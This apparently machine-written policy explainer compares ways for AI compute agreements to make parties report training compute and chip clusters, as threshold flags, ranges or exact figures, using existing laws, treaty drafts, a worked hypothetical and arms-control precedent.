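# Threshold attestations versus quantity reporting in compute agreements

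## What a compute agreement counts, and three ways to report it

A compute agreement is a pact between states, or between companies, that limits or monitors the computing power they spend on artificial intelligence. Several research groups have drafted such agreements, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Most of the debate about these drafts concerns where to set the limits and how to catch cheats, but the parties first need to decide what each of them must report. A party could state only that none of its projects crossed an agreed size, give a rough range, or give the actual number. The choice affects how much a rival learns from the report and how much an inspector can do with it.

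### Why count computing power at all

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very long calculation on specialised chips, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Governments worried about dangerous models would presumably rather limit the dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They can count the computing power, or compute, in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final round of training starts whether the model will pass a given size. They add that outsiders can check hardware use without seeing the model, and that using more compute costs more, so a rule based on compute falls mainly on the richest developers.

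It also helps that the chips are conspicuous physical objects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly treat work as "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They also consider counting electricity, data or algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a cheat could easily hide them. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research recommends tracking chips rather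 than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain runs through a few bottlenecks.

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it is becoming a less reliable one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders had expected. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor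 might soon be enough to build something dangerous.

That worry is serious, but it concerns where to set the threshold and how long it will stay useful there. Anthropic itself responded by recommending a lower threshold, not by giving up on compute. Other measures also have problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, and finds three drawbacks. Loss also can't be measured until someone has trained the model.

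### Runs and clusters

A declaration can describe two quite different things, a training run or a cluster of chips, and the units are easy to confuse.

The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic, that the chips carry out. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24. An agreement needs a rule for counting these operations, because chips can calculate with numbers of different precision and work faster with less precise ones. The MIRI draft uses the raw count of operations or the equivalent count in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

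The same draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other learning methods. This includes pre-training (the first long round of training) and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It excludes inference, which is using a finished model to answer users' questions. Inference uses many of the same chips, sometimes in very large numbers, but it doesn't change the parameters.

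A cluster here means a set of chips that share a site or have connections fast enough to work on one job together. Its size is a rate, the number of operations the chips could perform each second at full speed. Chip models differ greatly in speed, so drafters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used NVIDIA chip. One H100-equivalent is about 10^15 operations per second at peak (989 trillion, in the MIRI draft's definition). The unit also stays fixed while the hardware changes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

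The size of a cluster determines how quickly it can complete a run of a given size. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents has a peak rate of about 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days. On 16 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about twenty years. Real chips don't sustain their peak rate, so both runs would take longer, and estimating how much compute a given run actually used is a separate problem. The difference in time still explains why a treaty that limits runs would also limit clusters. The MIRI draft bars groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which makes a large forbidden run on unmonitored hardware impractically slow.

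Baker and colleagues therefore ask for separate declarations of the large clusters an organisation owns and of what it used them for. Borrowing terms from computer security, they call the party that makes the declaration the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, or more plainly, the declaring party and the verifier. The declaring party may be a company, or a state answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be an international body or the rival state.

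### Reporting lines and caps

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for two kinds of line with very different consequences.

A reporting line is the amount above which a party may carry out an activity but must declare it. A cap is the amount above which the agreement prohibits the activity, even if the party declares it. The MIRI draft sets a reporting line at 10^22 FLOP, above which a run also needs approval and monitoring, and a cap at 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a reporting line. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks, but may continue.

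Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposals in much the same way, into "regulated" and "strict" thresholds. Only four of the eight proposals they cover set numbers, and those numbers differ widely. The proposals by Andrea Miotti's group and by Anthony Aguirre both start regulating at 10^25 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^27. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need a licence under either proposal but would be illegal under the MIRI draft. The same two proposals also cap cluster capacity, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

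### Flag, bin and figure

Suppose the parties agree on a threshold, L, and one of them carries out a run of size x. The agreement can require that party to report x in one of three forms.

A flag shows only whether x is above L. A bin shows which of several agreed ranges contains x, for example 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. A figure gives x itself, to a precision the agreement sets, such as two significant figures.

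Flags, bins and figures all place x in a range, and they differ in how finely they divide the possible amounts. To set up bins, the parties choose a series of cut points and report which two of them x falls between. The simplest rule for an amount exactly on a cut point is to put it in the lower range, since a reporting line catches only amounts above it. If the parties keep only one cut point, at L, two ranges remain, one up to L and one above it. Reporting which of these x falls in is a flag, so a flag is the coarsest bin report that still gives any information. Adding cut points brings the report closer to a figure. Even a figure covers a range, since 9.2 × 10^24 to two significant figures stands for anything from about 9.15 to 9.25 × 10^24.

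A bin shows whether a run crossed the reporting line L only if L is one of the cut points. If L is 10^25 FLOP, for example, a declared range of 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not show whether the run crossed it.

McCandlish's remark about Claude is close to a real-life flag because it places most of a year's models below 10^26 FLOP without giving the size of any of them. But a treaty flag would have to cover every run, and another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that "most" is consistent with the company's largest models having used more. At the other end of the range, Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) want companies to log all the compute they use in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and publish how it divides among uses. In their sample disclosures, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and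 20% under an agreement to slow.

The main dispute over reporting quantities is a trade-off between transparency and security, because figures precise enough to audit are also precise enough to be useful to a rival. They would reveal a party's strength, plans and readiness as well as whether it complies. Companies have a similar commercial concern, and IT之家 notes that AI laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Baker and colleagues expect states to be most protective of what they *do* with their chips, since a full declaration of use would include a laboratory's models and algorithms. They think the location and size of clusters are less sensitive, though an enemy could use that list to pick military targets, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Verifiers,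 however, want numbers they can test against something. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, take it as a premise that an outside auditor must be able to confirm how much computation actually ran. Existing rules fall well short of that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regulations it reviews has an independent technical means of checking that reported training compute is accurate.

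### The case of Country A

In a hypothetical example, Country A has joined an agreement with a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP per training run. It has one declared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents and reports every 90 days.

This site is small by industry standards. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development already used close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of this size draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Satellites can still usually find it, because its cooling equipment is far too large for an ordinary building of that size, unless the owner makes an effort to hide it.

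During the 90 days, A carried out three training runs, of 9.2 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It used another 8 × 10^24 FLOP to serve models it already had. All three training runs were below the reporting threshold, with the largest at 92% of it.

Under a strict reading of a reporting line, A would not have to report any of these three runs, since all are below it. To make the forms comparable, the example assumes that A must file a return for its cluster every period, whether or not a run crossed the line, and that the bin and figure versions of the return cover all the cluster's work. All three versions give the cluster's size in the same way and differ only in how they report its work.

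If the agreement asks for a flag, A's return reads:

> Declared cluster: 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training runs above 10^25 FLOP in this period: none.

Serving has no entry there, because the line applies only to training runs. If the agreement asks for bins, with a cut point at each power of ten, the return reads:

> Declared cluster: 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training runs in this period: three, each between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Serving existing models: between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

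And if it asks for figures, to two significant figures:

> The declared cluster has 10,000 H100-equivalents. Three training runs in this period used 9.2 × 10^24, 6.0 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving existing models used 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

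## What existing rules and treaty proposals ask parties to declare

Most existing government rules require nothing from a party that stays below the threshold, as Country A does. They differ much more in what they require above it. Some require little more than a declaration that the party has crossed the threshold, while others require it to report an amount or even list every chip.

### Notices that a party has crossed a line

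In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that comes closer to a pure threshold attestation than any other official text (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it was carrying out either of two "applicable activities" or planned to within six months. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring or building a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. The email would have to identify the activities but not state their size.

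The bureau would then send questions asking for more detail, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any clarification. The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour), and other matters of safety and national security. The list did not include an amount of compute. It was open-ended, so the bureau could have asked for one, but it did not have to.

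Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the rule was meant to carry out, demanded more about hardware. It directed the department to make cluster owners report each cluster's location and a figure for "the amount of total computing power available" in it. The bureau quoted this instruction in the rule's introduction but left it out of the listed topics. The rule also applied to a narrower class of clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order's definition started at 100 gigabits per second, so a very large cluster linked at 200 would have been covered by the order but not by the rule.

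The proposal did contain a negative flag, which is rare. A company that had reported an activity would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report, and could then stop. In the introduction, this confirmation means that nothing has changed since the last report, but in the binding text it means that the company has no applicable activities. The difference matters for a company that still owns a huge cluster. Because acquiring a cluster is a one-time event, an owner that bought nothing new and trained nothing large could presumably report "none" seven times and then stop reporting while its cluster was still running. A company that had never reported would send nothing, whether it was small or was hiding something.

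The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded either threshold, and it promised to keep their answers confidential. On 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposal was written to carry out.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that this presumption is the main way compute brings a model under the Act's systemic-risk rules. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The Act's recitals point out that developers allocate compute well in advance, so a provider will often have to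 notify before training ends.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider's notice to the Commission must include the information necessary to demonstrate that its model meets the condition for systemic risk. The article does not mention a number of FLOP, but where the condition is an amount of compute, it's hard to see how a provider could demonstrate it without at least an estimate. The notice is therefore probably a threshold attestation with a compute figure as evidence. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so the public gets something close to a threshold attestation and the Commission keeps the figure.

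The list may include models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and omit models trained with more. Crossing that threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider may argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses none. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

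The American rule applied to a single run, while the AI Act adds up all the computation used to train a model. Country A's three runs were each below 10^25 FLOP, but together they total 1.82 × 10^25. An EU-style rule would therefore require a notice if the runs were successive rounds of training on the same model, but not if they produced three separate models. Neither regime would count the 8 × 10^24 FLOP that Country A used to serve its existing models. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the executive order with the AI Act, finds that neither attaches any duty to inference.

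California has since adopted a version of the American threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The act does not require developers to report how much compute they used.

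### Forecasts of runs and registers of chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the EU's, and requires much more for runs above it. The state must report each run before it starts and include an estimate of the total FLOP.

Post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model, has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general cap. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can prohibit large modifications.

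The estimate of total FLOP is a forecast. The draft sets no precision for it and does not expressly require a final count after the run. The estimate is also the least intrusive part of the report, which must include all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The treaty's technical body may then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Although the draft restricts what inspectors can take away, a state that objects to giving its rival a FLOP figure would object much more to these other requirements.

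The proposal asks for the code because it is meant to guard against better algorithms as well as larger runs. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the monitoring is partly meant to help the technical body track how fast methods are improving. The amount of compute determines which runs inspectors examine, but they mostly examine the method used.

The draft requires each state to submit a register of its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty's start. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they connect, and their serial numbers where available. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction. The draft also forbids splitting clusters to avoid registration.

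Country A has a single cluster, so it could probably produce this register easily. But all three of its training runs exceed the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and even the smallest is three times the cap, so A would be reporting violations.

Rivals have exchanged information this detailed under earlier treaties. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, including tonnage. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their bases and almost all the telemetry from missile tests, which is the data a missile's sensors send back in flight. The telemetry is the more interesting precedent for compute because it described how the weapons performed. The precedent isn't conclusive, since missile tests are rare and the other side can usually see them anyway, while a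 data centre runs continuously and out of view.

The draft is less definite about what a state must declare on the everyday use of its chips. States must accept continuous on-site verification of chip use, and the methods "may include" having the operator declare its workloads and rerunning them to check the declaration. The technical body would choose among these and other methods later, so the draft leaves open whether A would have to declare its serving, and in what form. Baker and colleagues go further by proposing a separate declaration of use, though they set no numerical threshold for it or for ownership.

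### Where the proposals draw their lines

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are and five include reporting of compute use. The proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues includes neither. It relies on other controls, such as limits on chip production, identity checks on customers who rent compute, and firmware that requires a valid licence for a chip to run, which leaves the chip's owner with less to declare.

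The table lists the two official texts alongside the four proposals with numerical thresholds. In the Miotti and Aguirre proposals, the reporting threshold is the point at which a party needs a licence.

| Text | Run: report above (FLOP) | Run: banned above (FLOP) | Cluster: report above | Cluster: banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule | 10^26 | no cap | 10^20 operations per second | no cap |
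| EU AI Act | 10^25, total per model | no cap | no line | no cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 (post-training 10^23) | 16 H100-equivalents | no cap inside monitored facilities |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 operations per second | 10^19 operations per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no line | 10^25 | no line | no cap |

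The lines for runs and clusters work together. Suppose a company owns a cluster just too small to declare and uses it for a run just large enough to report. At full speed, the time it needs is

time = (reporting line for runs) ÷ (reporting line for clusters).

Under the Miotti proposal, a cluster at the declaration threshold would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17, or 10^8 seconds, to finish a reportable run, which is a little over three years. Anyone who could finish one in a reasonable time would already have a declared cluster, so the verifier would know where to look. The same calculation gives about 116 days under Aguirre's proposal and less than twelve days under the American rule. In practice a run would take longer, but under the American rule a company could still have completed a reportable run within a month or so on a cluster it didn't have to report to the Commerce Department.

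Scher and colleagues did this calculation for their own draft and found that, under realistic but optimistic assumptions about the chips, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their cluster threshold therefore does little to help catch unreported runs just above the reporting threshold. They accept this because they chose the cluster threshold to prevent runs above the cap.

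Country A's cluster is well above the reporting line in all three treaty proposals that have one for clusters. Its exact peak is 9.89 × 10^18 operations per second, about 1% below the legal cap in the Miotti proposal. None of A's three runs would need a licence under that proposal, since all are below 10^25 FLOP. The same 90 days of activity could break the treaty three times under one draft, while under another only the cluster's size would be a concern.

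### How far the texts are hybrids

For hardware, these texts are mostly hybrids, in which a threshold determines who must report and everyone above it must give a figure. The executive order worked this way, and so does the register in the Scher draft, since a list of individual chips can be added up to get the total.

The description fits training runs less well. It fits the Scher draft, and it fits the EU's rules if "demonstrate" implies an estimate. It does not fit the American proposed rule or California's law, under which crossing the compute threshold subjects a developer to duties concerning security, testing and incidents. These rules use compute to identify the companies worth questioning, so once a regulator has found a company, it may not matter much whether the run took 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 operations.

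Treaty drafters have a better reason to ask for the amount of compute used, because most of their proposals also include a cap. Under the Scher draft, a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful with approval and a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is prohibited, so an inspector who knows only that both crossed the reporting threshold can't tell which one is lawful. None of the official texts has a cap, so they can be less precise. The Al Ramiah proposal is an exception because it has a cap but doesn't require reports of compute use. It tries to enforce the cap through the hardware instead.

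Almost none of the existing rules or proposals ask parties to report compute in bins, or ranges. The closest is the EU's model documentation, whose precision depends on who receives it. This is a little surprising, since a range seems like the obvious compromise between secrecy and checking. Perhaps domestic regulators have never needed it because they can ask companies for the number and promise to keep it confidential. Under a treaty, a rival may be the one reading the report.

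Requirements to state that there is nothing to report are also rare. The American proposal asks for seven such quarterly statements, but elsewhere a party below the threshold reports nothing. A treaty would probably work better if it required the statement. A state that hides a large run breaks the rules either way, but it can more easily claim a misunderstanding if it never signed a statement that there was no such run.

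### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Nothing the United States and China have announced so far would require either of them to declare any compute. Their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The summit did produce a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which both governments confirmed, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

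The channel is a kind of reporting arrangement, but nobody has said what would trigger a report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Little had changed almost two months later, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Such warnings would have no agreed threshold, since each government would decide for itself what counts as serious. They would also cover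 only incidents, so a party could train a model of any size without having to send one.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards, however, that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a rule about conduct, and neither side announced any way to check compliance.

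The United States is still trying to limit how much compute China has. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own supply.

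The US government can track Nvidia's sales much more easily than the output of Chinese factories, so the more chips China makes for itself, the more any future chip register would presumably depend on the Chinese government's own declarations. Outsiders' knowledge is already incomplete. The Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use includes about 1.1 million AI chips attributed to China without a known owner.

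Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

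## How much a flag, a bin and a figure each disclose

Any report that helps a rival check compliance can also help it in a conflict. This problem is much older than AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat it as the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. The more familiar explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they point out that a state could remove its rival's fear by giving it enough access to see for itself. States usually refuse because the rival would see other things too.

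### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could secretly build weapons, and the other watches it and can respond with an arms race or an attack. If the first state opens itself to monitoring, the watcher detects a secret attempt to arm with probability τ in each period. A deal then has to meet two requirements. The first is that τ must be high enough to deter cheating:

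δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k, succeeds within one period with probability λ, and if it succeeds gives the cheat G more than it would get under punishment. The left-hand side is what the cheat could lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. The cheat loses S if the attempt succeeds, since new weapons soon become obvious, or if the attempt fails and the watcher notices. The factor δ, which is below one, discounts the next period.

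The second requirement is that openness (τ) must not be too high, because beyond some level the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. Openness therefore has a minimum and a maximum, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. They count voluntary reports as a form of openness, along with inspectors and overflights, and note that a rival may infer more from reports than the reporting state meant to disclose.

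The history they examine fits the model fairly well. They argue that Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use whatever the inspectors saw to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit capital ships, which they could count through espionage. That may also explain why the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty were willing to declare tonnages, since declaring the figures would give little away if rivals could find them out anyway.

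Most of these cases concern inspectors, who see whatever is in the room, whereas a declaration contains only what the drafters ask for. So the history is better evidence for the trade-off in general than for the danger of disclosing any particular number. The trade-off may also not be the whole explanation, because uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

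In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that how severe the trade-off is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much the rival could learn without help. They suggest that a method that showed only compliance might face no trade-off. Of the three forms of report, a flag comes closest to showing only compliance.

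### What the amounts reveal about Country A

All three versions of Country A's return give the size of its cluster, so a rival can work out the most A could have computed in 90 days, about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The flag discloses very little about how much of that A used. From the bins, the rival can tell that the three training runs and the serving used a total of between 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5% to 52% of the maximum. The figures add up to 2.62 × 10^25 FLOP, or 34%. No cluster runs at full speed all the time, so the remaining 66% isn't all idle capacity. But a rival that knew how efficiently such clusters usually run could estimate how much capacity A had to spare in an emergency.

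The figures also show how close A came to the reporting line. Its largest run could have grown by less than 9% before crossing it. If the agreement also had a cap, the figures would show how much further A could legally go.

A rival needs several returns to see how fast A is building up. Suppose A's largest runs in the three previous periods were 1.2, 2.3 and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly doubling each time. Every flag would have been "none", and every bin would have been 10^24 to 10^25, because the whole year's growth fits within a single factor-of-ten bin. Only the figures would show the doubling, and a rival could use them to predict a run of about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the next period.

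Spare capacity, distance from the limit and speed of growth are part of a party's posture, meaning its strength, plans and readiness as opposed to whether it complies. Disclosing posture can be useful. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a bargain in which the United States and China both keep developing AI but accept some monitoring so that neither takes the other by surprise. Early warning is the whole purpose of this agreement, so a report that hid a rival's growth for a year would partly defeat it. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

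### Measuring the difference in bits

Information theory measures what all three forms of report disclose on a common scale, in bits. A rival learns one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an answer that had probability p conveys log2(1/p) bits, so a surprising answer conveys more than an expected one. The score for a form of report is the average number of bits its possible answers convey, weighted by their probabilities.

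The score depends on what the rival expected beforehand. Suppose it knew only that a run was equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. That scale covers five decades, each with a probability of one fifth. A flag at 10^25 has three decades below the line and two above it, so on average it conveys

0.6 × log2(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log2(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

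One-decade bins have five equally likely answers and convey log2(5), or about 2.3 bits.

A figure to two significant digits can take 90 values in each decade, from 1.0 to 9.9, or 450 across five decades. It conveys at most log2(450), or 8.8 bits, on average, and would reach that only if all the values were equally likely. With runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a run is about nine times as likely to round to 1.1 as to 9.9, which lowers the average to about 8.5 bits.

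For Country A's largest run, the three forms compare as follows:

| Form | Average for any run (bits) | A's declaration (FLOP) | Information in that declaration (bits) | Largest possible amount ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.97 | not above 10^25 | 0.74 | 1,000 |
| Bin | 2.3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Figure | at most 8.8 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 10.0 | 1.01 |

A's figure conveys more than the 8.8-bit maximum because that maximum applies only to the average, and 9.2 is one of the less likely values. If the three runs are unrelated, their bins convey about 7 bits in total and their figures about 28. The flag does not show how many runs there were.

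In practice, a rival would start with better information than this. Once it knows the size of A's cluster, it can rule out any run above 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP within the period. This lowers the top of the scale by more than a factor of ten, and the flag then conveys only 0.77 bits on average.

### What the measure misses

Counting bits treats them all as equally valuable. Nobody outside A is likely to care whether its largest run was 9.2 or 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a rival might care a great deal that A had crossed 10^25 for the first time. Suppose the rival put the chance of that at 1%. The flag would convey only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always the expected one. A declaration that A had crossed the line would convey 6.6 bits and might start a crisis. A flag that conveys very little on average can therefore still be the most sensitive thing a state declares.

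The score for one flag is also a poor guide to how much several flags disclose together. Two flags at different thresholds create three bins, and existing laws already do this. If a developer notifies the European Commission about a model that California's act doesn't cover, outsiders can conclude that training took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, allowing for differences in how the two laws count compute.

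Moving the reporting line can narrow the range further. Suppose A's first flag showed that its largest run was not above 10^25 FLOP. The parties then halved the line to 5 × 10^24, raised it to 8 × 10^24 and then to 9 × 10^24, and required new flags for past runs each time. If the run was above all three new lines, the four flags together would place it between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If each new line instead cut the remaining logarithmic range in half, about ten flags after the first would locate the run as precisely as a figure rounded to two significant digits.

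Some of this narrowing could happen unplanned, since an agreement may need to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Drafters can protect past runs by applying each new threshold only to later runs. Clusters are harder to protect because their capacity changes slowly, so a series of flags at different thresholds would gradually reveal it.

### Where to put the edges of bins

With bins, the parties agree on all the edges in advance, which avoids the uncertainty about how many flags a party will eventually have to give. The edges should generally be spaced by equal ratios, not equal amounts. With n bins between a lowest amount a and a highest amount b, each edge is (b/a)^(1/n) times the one before. For example, five bins from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP have edges a factor of ten apart.

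Five bins of equal width in FLOP would work very badly. Each would be about 2 × 10^26 wide, so the lowest would run from 10^22 to 2 × 10^26 and, on the logarithmic assumption, contain 86% of runs. The report would convey 0.84 bits on average, less than the single flag at 10^25. It would also be unfair to the parties with the largest runs, because the top bin would disclose their amounts to within 25%, while amounts in the bottom bin could differ by a factor of up to 20,000.

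Drafters should depart from equal ratios between bin edges when necessary to put an edge where a party's duties change. Duties in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues change at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so its bins would need edges at all three, which are already a factor of ten apart. An edge where no duty changes reveals something about a party's posture but doesn't help decide whether the party complied, although it may help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Each edge also adds a place where a small measurement error can put a run in the wrong bin.

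The top bin can be wide or have no upper limit. Only a few parties will ever be in it, and a narrow bin there would show which of them was ahead and by how much. But with a wide bin, the verifier learns least about the largest runs, which are probably the ones it worries about most. A wide top bin makes sense if the same duties apply to every run in it, but it is much less suitable for an agreement meant to provide early warning.

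### The production ranges in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical plants have declared their output in ranges for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires checking an enormous civilian industry for a small number of illegal activities. Part VIII of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers Schedule 3 chemicals, which could serve as weapons or ingredients for them but which industry makes in large quantities for ordinary purposes. A state must declare any site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year, and give the approximate amount as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

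These ranges follow all three rules for edges. The upper edge of each closed range is between five and ten times the lower edge. The lowest edge is the declaration line, and the next is 200 tonnes, above which a site is subject to routine inspection. The top range has no upper limit.

The level of detail the annex requires depends on the chemical. Part VII requires exact totals for the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, while Part IX uses broader ranges for organic chemicals that are on none of the schedules. Part IX is stricter about those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

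| Chemicals | Declare above | Form of the amount | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | figure | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | five ranges | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | four ranges, the highest above 10,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | three ranges, the highest above 10,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

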